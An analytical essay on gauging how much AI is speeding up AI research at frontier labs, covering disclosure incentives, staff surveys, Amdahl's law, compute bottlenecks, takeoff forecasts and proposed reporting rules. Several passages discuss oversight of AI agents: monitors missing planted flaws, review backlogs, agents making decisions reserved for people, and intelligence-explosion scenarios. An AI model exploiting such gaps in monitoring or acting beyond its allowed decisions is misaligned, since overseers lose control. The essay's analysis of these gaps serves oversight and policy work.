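A lab has reasons to exaggerate some numbers and play down others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell coding tools, so reporting a high share of AI-written code helps advertise their products. Anthropic published its latest figure in a document meant to sell shares. An invented figure is unlikely because the law punishes false statements in such a filing, but a company can still choose the most flattering unit of measurement.

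Research acceleration is more awkward for a company to publicize. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Chan and colleagues warned that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a threshold in a company's own policy could have the same effect.

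In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that an overall speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but "about 2" would have told readers more. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

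Labs also withhold some information entirely. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders need, since other developers could follow a detailed account of how AI speeds up research. OpenAI described its efforts to automate research in early September, as Сизов reported, but a company describing itself still decides what to disclose.

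The share of code that a lab credits to AI is probably too high, and its published estimate of how much AI speeds up its work is probably too low. Evaluators embedded in the lab would help correct both figures. Anthropic plans to bring in several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Among the metrics that need a company's cooperation, staff surveys take the least effort to collect. The best evidence on how reliable they are comes from a trial that METR published in July 2025. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer.

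That result is for early-2025 tools and is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers. In February, METR (2026) reported that returning programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, and their margin also included zero. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find programmers willing to work without it in a control group, and this may be impossible at a lab where Claude writes over 90% of the code.

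The gap between belief and measurement is the part of the 2025 trial that still matters. METR cited its earlier research on this gap when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Part of Anthropic's case rested on an internal staff survey, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among the non-public evidence. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

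In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions, and their average answer was that the company's strongest internal model had sped up their own work roughly 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had cut their time to 0.80 of normal when their time had actually risen to 1.19, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true speedup would be about 8-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor from different people with far better tools, and the error could be much larger.

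A speed-up of 12 or 8 for each researcher sounds inconsistent with a doubling of progress, but Cotra explains why it need not be. The capability of a model depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast:

(3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2

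If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as compute, 2.5 times is enough. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Cotra widens the range for algorithms to between 2 and 3 times, which requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to be larger still, and Cotra arrives at about 10 times.

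That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support for either number. Cotra started from METR's doubling and chose the exponents, and other people make the conversion very differently:

| Whose conversion | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
| --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | about 8 times |
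| Cotra | about 10 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | about 40 times |

The first, second and fourth rows come from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research thought that speeding up labour that much would do much more than double progress.

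A speed-up of 12 would therefore more than double the pace of AI progress by Redwood Research's conversion, but much less than double it by Anthropic's. Better survey questions, or even a trial that labs' staff agreed to join, would narrow the uncertainty about how much faster researchers work, but would not resolve the eightfold disagreement about how that affects the pace of AI progress.

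## From usage estimates to monitoring for a takeoff

A lab's researchers could work much faster with AI while its models improve only slightly faster. A forecaster who sees AI use rising therefore has to establish several other things before concluding that AI progress is speeding up.

| Step | What it requires | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More use makes tasks faster | AI saves more time than checking its work costs | METR's programmers in early 2025 took longer with AI and believed they had saved time |
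| Faster tasks make research faster | Those tasks take up much of researchers' time | The remaining work sets the pace |
| Faster research improves algorithms sooner | The lab has enough compute to test the extra ideas | Experiments wait for chips |
| Better algorithms speed up research again | Each generation of AI helps research more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it | The pace rises once and levels off |

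Usage estimates provide no evidence on the last three requirements, which need separate arguments.

### The work that AI does not do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster, then

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

If AI speeds up a fraction f of research work by a factor of s, the research takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time. Suppose AI writes 90% of a lab's code and coding takes up 40% of research time. Then f is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Even if AI wrote its share instantly, the other 64% of the work would remain, and research would go 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as fast.

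| Speed of the automated part | f = 0.36 | f = 0.60 | f = 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times faster | 1.22 | 1.43 | 1.82 |
| 10 times faster | 1.48 | 2.17 | 5.26 |
| Instant | 1.56 | 2.50 | 10 |

Most of the speed-up comes as automation nears completion. Moving from 90% to 95% instant automation doubles the speed-up, from tenfold to twentyfold. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), argues that this gives labs a growing incentive to remove people from the remaining steps. It cites Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

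The formula also makes some figures from inside Anthropic look inconsistent. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. If that work took no time and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be 1.35. A speed-up of 10 or 12, as staff polls and Cotra's calculation suggest, requires at least 90% of the work to take almost no time. Either AI also makes the work it shares with people many times faster, or the poll estimates are too high, or researchers have changed what they work on.

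The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed mix of tasks, so it doesn't account for the last possibility. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher may test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week choosing the best one. The 1.56 limit applies only to people who keep working as before, and a lab that reorganises around easy coding could exceed it.

A large speed-up can also come before full automation. By the formula, making 60% of the work ten times faster more than doubles the pace. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly because its argument left out substantial acceleration before full automation.

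### Whether compute limits the gain further

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful things to do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well one replaces the other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, and if it is below 1, whichever is scarcer holds back progress.

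Their model asks whether AI that fully replaces human researchers would make progress explode while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, this happens when

φ + λ > 1

where φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that progress would explode even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So the answer depends heavily on σ.

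They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But models also grew, so if the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Estimated this way, σ is −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

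The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, it could distort both estimates. They acknowledge that such a change could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

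The main reply to the compute argument is that experiments don't have to grow with the largest models. Researchers may learn enough from runs a thousandth of the size, or choose their experiments more carefully. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. The paper judges that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Some newer takeoff models don't address the question, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in both training and experimental compute.

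Labs can also buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that resembles Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is different from the compute researchers are given.

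If the lab bought the chips because of AI, AI could still deserve credit for the result. But the role of research compute matters for monitoring, because compute would then be both a cause of acceleration and something a regulator could measure or restrict. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that view.

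### How a takeoff model uses these estimates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models when AI will reach a series of milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast originally relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In August 2026 the group added two other inputs, revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers. It gives uplift the most weight.

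A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

The median inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The table shows how the wait in months changes with the inputs:

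| Coding uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range from its later trial) | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April 2026) | 9 | 13 | 19 |

Choosing the trial over the staff survey moves the date by 20 months. The doubling time matters just as much, since each month added to it moves the forecast date about four months later. The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model behind the later survey was unusually strong, and Kokotajlo chose 5, partly in deference to colleagues.

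The earlier survey figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. If the true starting point had been 1.5, the unadjusted doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 2.

The full model is more complicated because faster coding feeds back into algorithmic progress. Even so, an estimate of AI use mostly changes the predicted date of full coding automation. The speed of progress after that depends largely on "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and no public usage signal measures that.

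Changes to the model have moved its forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from partial automation. Within about three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

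METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and deliberately conservative assumptions. It doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, so its author considers it a forecast of when automation arrives, not how fast a takeoff would be.

In August 2026, all three of the AI Futures Project's methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

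### Updating on a warning sign

A forecaster can make this reasoning explicit with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if AI progress is accelerating / chance of the signal if it is not)**

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI research automation is causing a sharp acceleration, which is odds of 1 to 9. A signal then appears that is three times as likely with acceleration as without it. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second signal of the same strength appears and is independent of the first, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%.

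Now suppose the signals are a jump in pull requests marked as made with Claude Code and a jump in business payments to Anthropic. A popular new version of Claude Code would cause both, whether or not AI research was accelerating. Once pull requests have jumped, payments are likely to jump too, perhaps with 90% probability under acceleration and 75% without it. The jump in payments is only 1.2 times as likely under acceleration, so it moves the odds from 3:9 to 3.6:9. The probability of acceleration rises from 25% to 29%, rather than to 50%.

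Much of the evidence for acceleration depends on Anthropic. Claude Code dominates the marks that agents leave on GitHub, and Anthropic's growing share explains much of the revenue acceleration that Todd measured. The coding uplift in Kokotajlo's forecast relies partly on Anthropic's staff surveys. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, "lining up with other methods", though some of those methods also use Anthropic's data.

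METR's benchmark estimate has a similar problem, since the acceleration shrinks when other developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case some of the company's apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower estimate, the one that includes their models, less informative.

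A better second signal would come from another lab or be prone to different errors. Epoch AI had language models judge how long engineers' work on OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI, and used those judgments to estimate how much AI speeds the engineers up. It calls the result suggestive but not causal evidence. METR has looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which reflect results instead of AI use.

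AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People invented that technique, so a benchmark jump may be strong evidence that progress has sped up but only weak evidence that AI is doing the research.

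### What forecasters propose to watch

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think outsiders' attempts to infer it from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the labs.

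One proposal is for governments to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's figures, the company is about halfway to the second threshold if only work that Claude leads counts, and far past it if collaboration is enough. Without a definition of "substantially", governments would argue about whether the threshold had been crossed instead of reconsidering their plans.

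The review warns against automatic tripwires, because policy has changed little even as AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable. It instead proposes an approach like quantitative finance, in which analysts interpret many imperfect indicators that are updated frequently. Annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast. A dashboard would combine existing data on compute with data on AI's contribution to AI research, labs' results against their own risk thresholds, and the use of agents in critical work.

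Some of these indicators are already becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Scores on a dashboard based on benchmark tasks could therefore level off just as the underlying abilities began to improve much faster.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can yet score a forecast of a takeoff. An American intelligence agency ran tournaments from 2011 to 2015 that identified forecasters who consistently beat the baselines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a pilot study that METR ran in 2025 on forecasting the effects of AI research acceleration.

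A forecast about a usage signal needs a precise measure. SemiAnalysis's prediction that Claude Code would write 20% of public commits was hard to score because nobody published the current total. A better question might be what share of its research Anthropic will rate as led by Claude in August 2027, using the method it published in 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are hard to score for a different reason. They assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so if a government or lab slows it, a missed date won't show that the forecasting model was wrong.

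### Reporting instead of inference

Companies could report how much of their AI research they have handed to AI, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, current rules mostly don't require this. California and New York require safety frameworks and transparency reports, and companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have committed to giving the AI Office reports on their models. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks across the United States and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers, but it also largely stops short of requiring companies to disclose their automation levels. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making such reporting mandatory.

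Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common reporting standard. Instead of the share of code written by AI, which has little room left to grow, they would ask labs for:

- the level of automation in each category of research task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task
- the compute that agents can spend on experiments without approval
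- the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers
- the time staff take to review and fix a problem that a monitor has flagged
- the decisions that only people may make, and any case in which an agent made one anyway

The breakdown by line of research would show whether AI leads all the work in any one line, which a company-wide percentage does not show. Suppose a lab has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If those tasks are spread evenly, people still lead most of the work in every line. If ten of them make up one whole line, AI leads all the research in that line, but the company still reports 26%.

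Review times could serve as an alarm. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, out of 50 to 100 million by Pistillo and colleagues' estimate. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at that rate would take nearly two years. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but a growing backlog would show that agents were doing more than people could review.

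Reporting rules would still need outside checks, because a lab would classify its own work. METR had unusually deep access for its assessment of Anthropic, yet partway through it lost a planned check of the compute devoted to safety. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full disclosure would not have settled everything. Public signals would still help regulators decide when to ask questions. If a lab reported no change in automation while its research compute tripled, a regulator would have reason to look more closely.

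### False alarms and missed ones

How much evidence to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs F and a missed acceleration costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of acceleration exceeds

**F / (F + M)**

The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50% if they are equally harmful. The 25% probability after one warning sign therefore justifies any response for which a miss would be more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. Asking a lab for data or sending in evaluators probably qualifies. Halting a training run needs stronger evidence because a false alarm would do much more harm.

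Sarma and colleagues caution that the harms of overreacting are easy to underestimate because they are diffuse. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost, whereas a missed acceleration would be much more visible. They recommend measures that are useful on any timeline, such as evaluation capacity and technical staff in government.

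One alarm may have come late, since METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. False alarms in public data are easier to find. For example, when a tool starts signing its commits, the change can look like a surge in use.

Watching more signals helps with missed alarms but produces more false ones. Suppose a forecaster tracks ten independent signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and a 30% chance of firing in a month of real acceleration:

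| Rule | Chance of an alarm without acceleration | Chance of an alarm with acceleration | Belief after an alarm, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one signal fires | 40% | 97% | 21% |
| At least two signals fire | 9% | 85% | 52% |

Requiring two signals removes most of the false alarms and misses few real accelerations. This works only because the signals are independent. If all ten depended on Claude Code, one change to the product could set off several at once, and requiring a second signal would prevent almost no false alarms of that kind.
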